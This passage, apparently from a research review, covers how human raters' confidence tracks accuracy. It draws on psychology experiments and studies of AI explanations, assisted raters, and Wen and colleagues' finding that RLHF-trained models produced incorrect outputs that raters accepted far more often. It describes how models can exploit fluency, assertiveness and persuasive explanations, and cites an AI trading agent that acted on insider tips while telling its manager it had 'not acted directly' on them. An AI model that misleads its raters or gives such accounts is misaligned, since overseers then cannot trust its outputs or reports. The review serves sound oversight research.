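Juslin and colleagues attribute much of the remaining overconfidence to how researchers measure it. Someone who is purely guessing should report 50%, the bottom of the scale, so any slip in reporting can only make them look overconfident. Researchers also calculate overconfidence by subtracting accuracy from confidence, so when a group scores badly by chance, the questions look harder and the group looks more overconfident. After correcting for both problems, Juslin and colleagues predicted overconfidence of only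 3 points on representative questions at 50% accuracy. But they could apply the corrections only to data from their own laboratory, and they warn that errors in the corrections may add up. They also accept a modest real bias when people have to give a range for an unknown quantity.

The selection of questions thus explains a large part of overconfidence in general knowledge, but probably not all of it. The dispute is about calibration, which an overseer could correct if people were still more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but on some questions they are not.

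### When most people choose the wrong answer

In the 1970s, the psychologist Asher Koriat asked people to match pairs of foreign words, such as *chou* and *mei*, to English opposites, such as "beautiful" and "ugly". Some of the words came from languages the participants had never heard of. Participants were right 58% of the time, and their accuracy rose from 54% at the lowest of four confidence ratings to 66% at the highest. This was puzzling because they seemed to have no way of knowing which guesses were good. Koriat suspected that they were most confident in whatever answer most people find compelling, which in that set was usually correct. When he repeated the test with many pairs that most people get wrong, participants were more confident in their wrong answers to those pairs than in their right ones.

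Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, tested the same idea with general knowledge. He gave 41 students 105 two-choice questions and deliberately included many deceptive ones. He then sorted the questions by how the students had answered. At least 28 of the 41 chose the correct answer on 35 questions, and at least 28 chose the wrong one on 13. The other 57 had no clear majority. (If everyone had guessed throughout, only one or two questions would have had such a majority for the wrong answer.)

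Koriat measured metacognitive sensitivity with a correlation called gamma. Gamma compares each right answer with each wrong answer by the same person, leaving out pairs with equal confidence. It is the share of the remaining pairs in which the right answer had the higher confidence, minus the share in which the wrong one did. Gamma averaged 0.47 on the questions that most students got right, 0.04 on those with no clear majority and −0.24 on those that most got wrong. If ties are ignored, these values correspond to type 2 AUROCs of about 0.74, 0.52 and 0.38.

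According to what Koriat calls the consensuality principle, people are more confident in an answer when most people choose it, whether or not it is correct. On the 13 misleading questions, the students were right 23% of the time, and their mean confidence was 69%. Koriat split the students at the median score and found the same pattern in the higher-scoring and lower-scoring halves.

Gamma over all 105 questions was still positive, at 0.24. An overseer who checked only this overall figure would conclude that confidence was a modest but useful guide to accuracy, and would miss that higher confidence went with lower accuracy on one question in eight.

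Students also gave the majority answer faster, and when Koriat asked all the questions again after a short break, they repeated 86% of majority answers and 77% of minority answers. They were more confident in answers that they gave quickly or repeated. Speed and consistency are sensible cues to accuracy on most questions, but on the 13 misleading ones the wrong answers were faster and more consistent. In a later paper, *The self-consistency model of subjective confidence*, Koriat proposes that people call to mind a sample of considerations and base their confidence on how consistently these support the chosen answer.

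Training schemes that replace stated confidence with agreement or consistency would therefore go wrong on the same questions.

Koriat (2011) found the same principle in perceptual judgements. *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) reports 16 experiments in several domains. The relation between confidence and accuracy was positive on items that most people got right and consistently negative on items that most got wrong.

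Gigerenzer and colleagues conclude from their results that representative questions show how well people can judge their own knowledge, and that selected questions give a misleading measure of it. Koriat argues from these results that representative questions make people's judgment look better than it is. The popular answer to such a question is usually correct, so people who are merely confident in popular answers will seem able to tell right answers from wrong ones. On either view, good results on representative questions are little evidence of how well people judge their knowledge when the popular answer is wrong.

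The consensuality principle doesn't explain why an answer is popular, as Koriat acknowledges. An overseer also can't use it to spot misleading items in advance, because identifying them requires knowing the correct answers.

### Deceptive sentences and similar lures

Memory experiments have produced even larger reversals. William Brewer and colleagues had people study sentences such as "The absentminded professor didn't have his car keys". People may later recall that the professor *forgot* his keys, a natural inference but not what they read. In a 2005 experiment on recall, confidence was strongly related to accuracy for ordinary sentences but much less so for deceptive ones like this. Brewer and Sampaio (2006) then tested recognition and found that higher confidence went with lower accuracy for deceptive sentences.

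According to Koriat's summary of that study, recognition averaged 71% for ordinary sentences and 31% for deceptive ones. On a seven-point scale, mean confidence for ordinary sentences was 5.4 when people were right and 4.8 when they were wrong. For deceptive sentences, it was 5.0 when they were right and 5.8 when they were wrong. Errors on deceptive sentences had the highest mean confidence, so an overseer who mixed the two kinds of sentence and kept the most confident responses would have been most likely to keep those errors.

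Koriat compares several experiments that used gamma:

| Judgement | Items most people get right | Items most people get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in general-knowledge answers (Koriat, 2008) | 0.47 | −0.24 |
| Feeling of knowing an answer one cannot recall (Koriat, 1995) | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Confidence in recognising sentences (Brewer and Sampaio, 2006) | 0.26 | −0.44 |

Brewer and Sampaio treat deceptive items as a special case, in which people unconsciously reconstruct a memory and don't notice the error. Koriat thinks that confidence arises the same way for all items, and that the process that usually makes it accurate also makes it misleading on deceptive ones. If Koriat is right, raters have no separate inner signal that an item is misleading.

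Henry Roediger and Andrew DeSoto found both positive and negative correlations between confidence and accuracy in the same people with the same materials. The experiments are reported in Roediger and DeSoto (2014), in *Confidence and memory*, and in *Positive and Negative Correlations Between Confidence and Accuracy for the Same Events*. Participants studied words from categories and then said which words on a test they had seen. If the studied list contains many fruits but not "apple", and "apple" appears on the test, psychologists call it a related lure. Confidence and accuracy were positively correlated for studied words, but the correlation could be negative for related lures. Someone who wrongly remembers "apple" may feel sure because it fits the list, and someone who correctly rejects it may still hesitate.

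In *The Curious Complexity between Confidence and Accuracy in Reports from Memory*, Roediger, Wixted and Desoto review four main ways of calculating the relation between confidence and accuracy, and find that the choice of method also affects whether the correlation is positive or zero. Studied words and lures are like correct and incorrect outputs. An overseer who calculates one correlation over both could miss a reversal among the incorrect outputs, which are the ones that matter for the false positive rate.

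The relation between confidence and accuracy can also change while the items stay the same. *The Strength of Target Representations Drives Mnemonic Discrimination* tested people's memory after different delays, using lures of varying similarity to the items they had studied. At longer delays, low-confidence responses to lures were more likely to be correct than high-confidence ones, especially for the most similar lures. For studied items, high confidence still generally indicated accuracy.

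In a task devised by the psychologist Endel Tulving, people study photographs of scenes and then see two pictures side by side, one old and one new. In some pairs the new picture resembles the old one beside it, and in others it resembles a different picture they studied. People are more accurate on the first kind of pair but more confident on the second. *Does the Experience of Remembering Differentially Influence the Factual Accuracy of Recognition* describes this result as highly replicable. If each kind of pair were a separate batch, an overseer who checked the batch with lower average confidence would be checking the more accurate one.

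### More evidence for both options

Visual illusions are an extreme case of selected items. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that the pictures in textbooks on illusions probably produce more overconfidence than any other set of items, even though perception is generally reliable in everyday life. People judge those pictures with low accuracy. Other perception experiments have raised people's confidence without changing their accuracy.

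Koizumi, Maniscalco and Lau (2015) showed people two overlaid patterns of stripes, one tilted left and one tilted right, and asked which was stronger. Both patterns were faint in some displays and strong in others. The researchers adjusted the contrasts so that people were right equally often in both conditions, but people were more confident when both patterns were strong.

Zylberberg, Barttfeld and Sigman (2012) had found a likely reason. Their participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, or which of two groups of flickering bars was brighter. The researchers related small random fluctuations in the display to people's responses to see which evidence mattered. Confidence depended strongly on evidence for the chosen option and hardly at all on evidence for the other, a pattern called the positive evidence bias.

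Something similar happens in memory. In *Confidence in forced-choice recognition*, people choose which of two items they have seen before. They are more confident when memory evidence for the chosen item is stronger, but also when evidence for the rejected item is stronger, even though that should make them less sure. People seem to base their confidence only on the strength of the chosen item, which must usually be strong to be chosen over a strong alternative. Sanders, Cowell and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting confidence without boosting performance*, describe a related illusion in which remembering an item itself more strongly makes people more confident about where it came from, but not more accurate.

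In the stripes experiment, discrimination is the same in both conditions, so an overseer who looked only at discrimination would not notice the change in confidence. Within each condition, the change mainly harms calibration. When an overseer pools the two conditions, sensitivity also falls, because some of the variation in confidence then reflects how strong both patterns are, which is unrelated to accuracy.

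Webb and colleagues (2023) argue in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* that the positive evidence bias makes sense given what people normally see. They trained neural networks to classify images and to predict whether each classification would be correct. The networks developed the same bias without being designed to, which the researchers attribute to the statistics of the images.

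A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose only one pattern, left or right, is ever present, and its contrast $c$ varies. Each pattern has its own signal, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The pattern that is present adds $c$ to its signal, and the absent one adds nothing. If left and right are equally common, the odds that the pattern is left, given signals $x_L$ and $x_R$, are

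$$\log\frac{P(\text{left})}{P(\text{right})} = g(x_L) - g(x_R), \qquad g(x) = \log \mathbb{E}_c\left[e^{cx - c^2/2}\right]$$

If contrast is always 2, $g$ is a straight line and only the difference between the signals matters. Signals of 2 and 1 give 88% confidence in "left", and so do signals of 3 and 2. But if contrast is equally likely to be 1 or 3, $g$ curves upward. Signals of 2 and 1 then justify 83% confidence, and signals of 3 and 2 justify 92%, because a signal of 3 is much harder to explain as noise.

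An observer who has learned this rule is well calibrated when only one pattern is present. But in the laboratory, the experimenter overlays both patterns and can strengthen them together. Raising both signals by 1 gives no information about which pattern is stronger, yet the observer's confidence rises from 83% to 92%.

If Webb and colleagues are right, asking people to take more care may not remove the bias, because it does not come from carelessness. Observers use the rule that works best for natural images, and it fails because the experimenter has changed the images. The cues in Gigerenzer and colleagues' theory fail on selected questions for much the same reason.

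### From a fixed set of items to a search

These experiments show that the relation between confidence and accuracy depends on the items. They can't show how much training on approval would change that relation, because each experimenter chose a limited set of items and didn't refine them in response to people's answers.

Koriat came closest to searching for misleading items. He collected deceptive questions from earlier papers and ran several pretests to make sure he had enough, but only 13 of the final 105 questions had a clear majority for the wrong answer. RLHF selects on a far larger scale, so misleading answers that are rare in an ordinary sample could become common.

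Another difference is that experimenters looked for questions that people would get wrong. In the studies that Juslin and colleagues reviewed, this lowered accuracy without raising average confidence. Training on approval could instead raise raters' confidence well above its level on natural items. It could also make the policy correct more often, in which case the overall result might be much better than on a set of trick questions.

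Koriat could look for topics on which most people already believe something false, but a policy usually has to answer whatever users ask, including many questions on which the popular answer is correct. However, a policy writes the text that the rater reads, so it can supply reasons that make an otherwise unconvincing wrong answer convincing. The students in the quiz experiments saw only a question and two short answers.

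A researcher with a fixed set of items can look up the correct answers, find the misleading items and measure the relation between confidence and accuracy on them separately. An overseer of a policy in training would have to repeat this every round, because the policy's outputs keep changing.

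## Experiments on fluency, length and persuasive explanations

Unlike the quiz experiments, which changed the questions, these experiments kept the content much the same and changed how easy it was to take in, how long it was, how certain it sounded, or what reasons came with it. None of them trained a model on rater approval, so they show which cues people respond to, but not how much training would lead a model to exploit them.

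### Ease of reading and hearing

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in information. Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true slightly more often than chance, and the hard-to-read ones at about chance. The colour of the letters has no bearing on whether a statement is true, so readable colours made people more likely to accept statements but gave them no help in telling true from false. Sound quality has a similar effect on approval. When Newman and Schwarz (2018) played people recordings of scientists talking about their work, people thought less of both the research and the researcher if the audio was poor.

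Carpenter and colleagues (2013) tested whether a fluent teacher makes students overconfident. Students watched one of two short videos in which an instructor used the same script to explain why nearly all calico cats are female. In one, she stood upright, kept eye contact and spoke smoothly without notes. In the other, she hunched over her notes and read haltingly. Students who saw the fluent version expected to remember more, but the two groups remembered about the same amount when tested about ten minutes later.

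In that study, the students' confidence was a prediction about their own memory, not output confidence or verdict confidence. Fluency made those predictions less well calibrated. The students did not have to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, so the study cannot show how fluency affects discrimination.

People can learn to stop trusting fluency. Unkelbach (2007) trained participants with feedback on statements, and the easy-to-read ones were mostly true for some participants and mostly false for others. The second group later judged new easy-to-read statements true less often. Raters might adjust to polished but incorrect outputs in the same way, but only if someone tells them which outputs were incorrect, and they may never find out when the work is hard to check.

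Fluent text may make people too trusting, but making text harder to read probably won't make raters more careful. Alter and colleagues (2007) reported that students solved more puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer when they read them in a faint, awkward font. (In one such puzzle, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, not 10.) Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found no effect on the number of correct answers. The difficult fonts slowed people down slightly, but there was little evidence that they made anyone think more analytically.

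### Length and stated certainty

Steyvers and colleagues directly studied how wording affects output confidence, using explanations written by language models. They recruited 301 U.S. adults online. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. All three models are old by 2026 standards, so the effect sizes may not carry over to current models.

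The researchers also measured each model's internal confidence. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave its chosen option. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability of "true". Participants never saw these numbers. The 122 participants who read ordinary explanations had AUROCs of about 0.6, well below those of the models' internal confidence.

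The choice of questions may have made people look more overconfident than they would be in normal use. The researchers spread the questions across the range of model confidence, so doubtful answers were more common than usual. GPT-4o got 63% of the chosen trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the 5,000 they came from, so someone with an accurate idea of its usual performance would have been overconfident on this set. But for PaLM 2 the difference was only one point (50% and 51%), and participants' calibration error was the largest of the three models. Selection also doesn't explain the low AUROCs well, because the models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better on the same set.

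The other 179 participants read altered explanations. The researchers prompted each model to write that it was not sure, somewhat sure or sure of its answer. They combined each level of certainty with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none, as in "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Each participant saw all nine resulting styles across different questions, and different participants saw the same answer in different styles.

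Output confidence rose with each step in stated certainty for all three models. It also rose with length, from bare statements to short explanations to long ones. But the extra text didn't help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements. The data were about four times as likely if length made no difference to discrimination as if it did.

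Length therefore acted much like the uniform rise in the cue model, which mainly damages calibration. Length could also damage discrimination if a policy learned to write at length only when its answer was weak, but this experiment included no model trained to do that.

Both AUROCs are lower than the 0.59 to 0.60 for ordinary explanations, probably because the researchers assigned the certainty statements without regard to whether the answer was correct, which added noise to people's confidence. The instructions also sometimes changed the content of an explanation as well as its tone. When GPT-3.5 had to explain briefly why it was unsure of A, the correct answer to a physics question, it concluded that the answer was D.

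Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the responses where the two matched, such as an "I am not sure" explanation for a low-confidence answer.

| Model | AUROC, ordinary wording | AUROC, matched wording | Calibration error, ordinary wording | Calibration error, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.589 | 0.694 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
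| PaLM 2 | 0.602 | 0.652 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o | 0.593 | 0.689 | 0.165 | 0.111 |

Discrimination and calibration both improved, though people still discriminated less well than the models' internal confidence did. The table probably overstates the gain, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence to get the best result on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUROC was 0.649 and the calibration error was 0.203, so the improvement was a little over half of that in the table. In a test with another 81 participants, the models rewrote their ordinary explanations in a more or less certain tone, and the researchers found a similar pattern.

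No participant used a model whose wording always matched its confidence. People who did might learn to rely more on the wording, but this would help them only as long as the wording kept matching. Training on rater approval could make the wording less accurate, because confident wording raises raters' confidence in an answer whether or not it is correct.

Better discrimination did not help participants answer the questions themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, they answered after reading the model's answer and chose the same option 82% of the time. Those who worked with GPT-3.5 were right 51% of the time, and the model was right 52% of the time. Across both multiple-choice models, when participants chose a different option, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Matched wording didn't change this. Participants could recognise more of the doubtful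 answers, but most didn't know enough to find the right one. An overseer who only needs raters to accept or reject outputs would still benefit from better discrimination.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. Adding phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." to the engine's answers lowered people's confidence in the system and made them agree with it less often, and they got more questions right. An exploratory analysis suggested that they followed fewer wrong answers.

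### Assertive wording and missed errors

A confident tone can also hide factual errors from raters. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable, and other instructions to use simple or complex language. Crowdworkers then marked whether each output contained various kinds of error, and the researchers checked 300 examples of each kind themselves.

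The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive outputs and narrower for cautious ones. The researchers found fewer errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, perhaps because cautious outputs were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers thought cautious outputs had more. The researchers also found fewer errors in outputs with complex language, while the crowdworkers' estimates hardly changed.

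This result is about the errors raters perceived, and the raters did not report how confident they were. It shows that they were more lenient towards assertive text, but not whether they became worse at telling accurate assertive outputs from inaccurate ones. But in a batch that mixed cautious and ordinary outputs, their preference for the ordinary ones would make them worse at telling accurate outputs from inaccurate ones. The comparison also depends on the researchers' own judgements, which they acknowledge are not strictly unbiased. They excluded refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% of outputs under the cautious instruction, but report that including them would not significantly change the conclusions.

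Assertiveness was associated with approval as well as with missed errors. Across outputs, the correlation between ratings of assertiveness and overall quality was 0.68. Hosking and colleagues note that the causation could run in either direction, since better answers may sound more assertive. In a separate set of 900 outputs, factual errors lowered the overall score much less than refusals did.

The same study found that a poor overall impression of an output can affect how people judge its facts. Some raters saw an output that a model had written for a different prompt. It was irrelevant but no less accurate. Raters were instructed to ignore the prompt when judging factual accuracy, but they still marked more factual errors in it. If the effect also works in the other direction, a rater who is pleased with an output will look less hard for mistakes.

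Only one comparison in the study concerns the effect of training. At any given quality score, Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B. Hosking and colleagues take this as evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than quality, but they call it preliminary because the two models' training also differed in other ways.

### Explanations and acceptance

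Explanations could in principle help raters judge accuracy better than length or tone do, because a rater can check the reasons. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this with an AI system that was about as accurate as their participants. People classified reviews as positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school admission test, with the AI's recommendation shown. The recommendations improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong recommendations, without making them better at telling the two apart.

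Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found much the same result with language model answers. In their experiment, 308 people answered factual questions, and explanations increased their reliance on the model's correct and incorrect answers alike. People relied less on incorrect answers when the response included sources or when the explanation was inconsistent.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, measured confidence as well as acceptance. They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge a selected set of hard claims that other people had written to fool fact-checkers. GPT-3.5 used ten Wikipedia passages about each claim to produce a verdict and a short explanation, and its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

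Participants were right 59% of the time with no help, 74% with the explanation and 73% with the ten passages. Reading the explanation took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the passages. The explanation looks like the better form of help overall, but these figures don't show how accurate participants were when the AI was wrong.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Implied d' |
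|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 51% | 0.25 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 0.91 |
| AI explanation | 87% | 65% | 0.74 |
| AI arguments for both sides | 73% | 44% | 0.76 |
| Passages and AI explanation | 87% | 57% | 0.95 |

The d' values come from applying the standard formula to the two percentages, with the AI's verdict as the output that participants accept or reject. Participants who saw only the claim or the passages didn't know the AI's verdict, so their figures show how often they happened to agree with it. Each figure for wrong verdicts comes from only about 70 judgements, so small differences between these figures mean little.

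Compared with no help, the explanation improved discrimination (d') but also raised the false positive rate from 51% to 65%. People given the explanation had slightly lower discrimination than people given the passages, and their false positive rate was 19 points higher. Adding an argument for the other side mostly made people less lenient. The false positive rate fell to 44%, but people also accepted fewer of the AI's correct verdicts, and discrimination was about the same as with the single explanation.

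Participants rated their confidence in their own judgements (verdict confidence) from 1 to 5. Average confidence was low with no help, but in the other groups it was above the middle of the scale even for wrong judgements. People who saw only the explanation were less confident than people who read the passages, whether their judgements were right or wrong. The explanation therefore made people accept more wrong verdicts without making them more confident than the passages did. Si and colleagues compared average confidence for right and wrong judgements but did not calculate metacognitive sensitivity, so the study cannot show whether explanations made confidence a worse guide to which judgements to keep.

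In 41% of the cases where participants rejected a wrong explanation, they did so because it contradicted itself. For example, the AI said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. One participant noticed that the explanation sounded as if it agreed with the claim. Training on approval would tend to remove contradictions that raters notice, but a model that contradicts itself less often may still be wrong, so raters could lose this way of catching errors.

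### Deliberately deceptive explanations

Danry and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of AI explanations that were meant to deceive, unlike those from GPT-3.5 in the fact-checking study. In their online experiment, people judged whether news headlines were true, with an AI system that classified each headline and sometimes explained why. The researchers had used a language model to write both honest and deceptive explanations.

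Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. They also increased belief in false headlines, and reduced belief in true ones, more than incorrect classifications without explanations did. Being good at reflective thinking did not necessarily protect people. Explanations were less persuasive when their reasons didn't logically support the conclusion, so people were paying some attention to the argument.

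Belief in a headline is closer to output confidence than acceptance is. Here, the explanations made true headlines seem less credible and false ones more credible, so participants became worse at telling them apart, not just more lenient. But the researchers asked for deceptive arguments. Only an experiment on an RLHF-trained model can show whether RLHF produces misleading arguments when nobody asks for them.

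### Assisted raters in 2026

All but one of the experiments so far used systems from 2024 or earlier. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested assistance from much newer models on tasks closer to an overseer's work. The tasks included deciding whether a chatbot's message was deceptive and whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, along with factual and reasoning questions. 416 raters gave 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items. The group's answer for each item was the most common answer among three raters.

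Some raters worked alone, and others had one of two kinds of help:

- **Candidate answers:** Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested up to three answers, each with a short reason. The rater saw them in random order and did not see how confident the model was in each.
- **Subtasks:** Gemini 3 Flash divided the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater. The rater could edit any of them.

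Overall accuracy barely changed, at 62.5% without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. The researchers then divided the items by whether the assisting model had answered correctly on its own.

| Raters | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, compared with Sonnet | 76% | 36.7% |
| With Sonnet's candidate answers | 84% | 20.6% |
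| Alone, compared with Gemini | 78% | 36.2% |
| With Gemini's subtasks | 89% | 21.8% |

Out of every 1,000 items, Sonnet got about 347 wrong. Unassisted groups answered 127 of those correctly, and groups that saw Sonnet's suggestions answered about 71 correctly. An overseer who uses raters to catch a model's mistakes would therefore lose nearly half of the corrections if those raters saw the model's suggestions, and the loss would barely show in overall accuracy. As in the fact-checking study, help from a model made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

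The effect varied greatly between tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is appropriate to treat groups of people differently. On factual search questions, candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. The assisting models could not search the web for these questions, but the versions the researchers used for comparison could, so some of the advice was probably worse than the comparison suggests. On detailed plans that a household robot should have refused, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks.

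Raters often missed the right answer even when it was in the list. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception task and 16% of the time on a task about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Showing evidence without a verdict may work better. Shi and colleagues cite work by Jain and colleagues in which raters relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but not the model's conclusion.

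Within each dataset, different people worked with and without help, so these results don't show individual raters giving up correct verdicts. Shi and colleagues collected the conditions in separate studies and have no record that they assigned raters at random, so they describe the differences as observational. Some of the gap could come from differences between the groups of raters.

Their selected examples show what assisted errors can look like, though not how common they are. In one, an AI trading agent bought shares after insider tips. It told its manager about the tips but wrote that it had "not acted directly" on them. The dataset classes the message as non-deceptive because it disclosed the tips. All three unassisted raters agreed, with confidence of 75%, 75% and 50%. All three raters given candidate answers called the message deceptive, but with confidence of only 50%, 25% and 50%.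 An overseer who kept only high-confidence verdicts would have discarded these errors.

On another item, raters had to choose which of two replies about music and hormones a user had preferred. All three unassisted raters chose the user's preferred reply, each with 50% confidence. All six assisted raters chose the other reply, two of them with 100% confidence. These look like confident errors, but the raters had not seen the earlier conversation, which might explain the user's choice.

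Raters assisted by a model sometimes make errors that the model didn't make. Gemini, working alone, correctly identified the Danish film director Nicolas Winding Refn from a puzzle about birth years. The subtasks did not show raters this answer. Each of the three raters started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and each arrived at a different wrong director.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether confidence could recover the lost corrections. They used an individual rater's answer when the rater's confidence, rescaled to reflect actual accuracy, was higher than the model's, and the model's answer otherwise. On items that the model got wrong, the combined answers were 7.2 points less accurate with raters who had candidate answers than with unassisted raters. With subtasks, the difference was 1.7 points, and the data were consistent with no difference.

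Raters with subtasks reported higher confidence than unassisted raters, so this rule used their answers more often. Over all items, the combined answers were 0.5 points less accurate with assisted raters than with unassisted raters, again consistent with no difference. The test did not measure metacognitive sensitivity, but an overseer who followed this rule would have given assisted raters more influence because of their higher confidence, with no measurable gain in accuracy.

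## The main experiment on a trained model, and the dispute over it

In Danry and colleagues' experiment, a language model was instructed to write deceptive explanations. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF leads a model to produce misleading outputs without being instructed to. People judged the model's outputs from before and after RLHF, and they accepted many more of the incorrect outputs produced after training. Other researchers have since found problems in the training that make it hard to say how far this result applies to ordinary RLHF.

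### Tasks, rewards and raters

In the reading task, the policy answered questions about passages from the QuALITY dataset. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), too long for most people to read in the three minutes raters had. The researchers cut each question down to two options, the correct answer and the most popular wrong one. The policy had to choose an option and argue for it.

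In the programming task, the policy wrote Python programs to solve problems from the APPS dataset. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, and problems had 34 tests on average.

Both policies started as open models with about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers first trained them to imitate examples, then applied a standard RLHF algorithm with one of three rewards:

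- For reading, a task-specific reward model learned to predict how people had rated similar answers and arguments in an earlier study of AI debate.
- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models and vote for the better one.
- For programming, there was no reward model. A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

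The programming reward imitates how raters work. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between raters. True correctness correlated with them at only 0.49. No human ratings went into this reward, so the programming experiment is RLHF only in a loose sense.

The reading raters were 35 native English speakers from a freelancing website, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The programming raters were 10 engineering and computer science students with Python experience. The researchers started with 45 readers and 20 programmers, but after a practice round they dropped readers who did badly, especially those who always agreed with the model's arguments, and programmers who cheated or were careless. The remaining raters were probably harder to mislead than ordinary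 crowdworkers.

Readers could see the whole passage during their three minutes. Programmers had ten minutes and could run each program on their own tests. The raters didn't know which policy wrote an output, and no rater saw the same question twice.

For each output, raters chose 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% as the chance that it was correct, which is their output confidence. The researchers counted ratings above 50% as approval, so approval in this study means accepting an output as correct. They counted a rating of 50%, or "unsure", as a rejection.

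### Where the extra approval went

Each comparison used 250 questions.

| Training | Approval | Correctness | Wrong verdicts | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | up 9.4 points | down 1.8 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | up 6.0 points | little change | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | up 14.3 points | little change | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

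The false positive rates come only from questions that both policies got wrong, so the rise can't be due to the trained policy failing on different questions, where errors are harder to spot.

Approval can rise because raters accept more correct outputs, more incorrect ones, or both. The published figures are enough to separate these. Let $A$ be the share of outputs that raters accept, $E$ the share of verdicts that are wrong, and $P$ the share of outputs that are correct. An incorrect output that a rater accepts adds to both $A$ and $E$, and a correct output adds to one or the other. This gives

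$$\text{accepted and incorrect} = \frac{A + E - P}{2}, \qquad \text{accepted and correct} = \frac{A - E + P}{2}$$

The same formulas work for changes. Wen and colleagues report that, with the general reward, approval rose by 9.4 points, wrong verdicts rose by 7.4 points, and correctness fell by 1.8 points. So out of every 1,000 outputs, raters accepted about 93 more incorrect ones and one more correct one.

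If correctness didn't change in the other two comparisons, raters accepted about 108 more incorrect answers and 48 fewer correct ones with the task-specific reward, and about 140 more incorrect programs and no additional correct ones in programming. A developer who tracked only approval would have believed the policies had improved by 6 to 14 points.

Chance is unlikely to explain these results, although the samples are small. Each false positive rate is based on about 100 questions. With one judgement per question, the margin of error on each increase would be about 13 points, and all three increases are larger than that. Error rates rose for 76% of raters with the general reward, 71% with the task-specific reward and 90% in programming. The programming result is the least certain because it depends on ten people, and its p-value of 0.049 is barely below the usual threshold of 0.05.

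Raters tried at least as hard with the trained policy's outputs. Readers used their full three minutes for both policies. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

### How well raters could tell correct answers from incorrect ones

To check whether raters became worse at discriminating, and not just more lenient, one needs d', which Wen and colleagues don't report. The values below are this report's own estimate for the reading task. They assume that half the answers are correct, so that

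$$\text{hit rate} = 1 + \text{false positive rate} - 2 \times \text{error rate}$$

| Reading policy | False positive rate | Implied hit rate | Estimated d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (general comparison) | 46.7% | 65.1% | 0.47 |
| After training on the general reward | 70.2% | 73.8% | 0.11 |
| Before training (task-specific comparison) | 41.0% | 55.2% | 0.36 |
| After training on the task-specific reward | 65.1% | 48.1% | −0.44 |

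With the general reward, raters became more lenient and also lost most of their ability to discriminate. With the task-specific reward, they accepted incorrect answers more often than correct ones. A coin would have done better. (The margin of error on that 58.5% error rate is at least six points, so it is more certain that discrimination fell than that it fell below zero.)

The assumption that half the answers are correct is reasonable for the general reward, where accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% after. A more serious problem is that the false positive rates come from a subset of the questions and the error rates from all of them. Together, they imply that approval rose by 16 points with the general reward, when it actually rose by 9.4. Across all the questions, the false positive rate probably rose by about 17 points instead of 23.5.

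This hardly affects d'. When half the outputs are correct, the gap between the hit rate and the false positive rate is 1 minus twice the error rate. With the general reward, the gap shrank from 18 points to 4, whatever the false positive rate was. If the false positive rate after training was 64% instead of 70%, d' would still be about 0.1.

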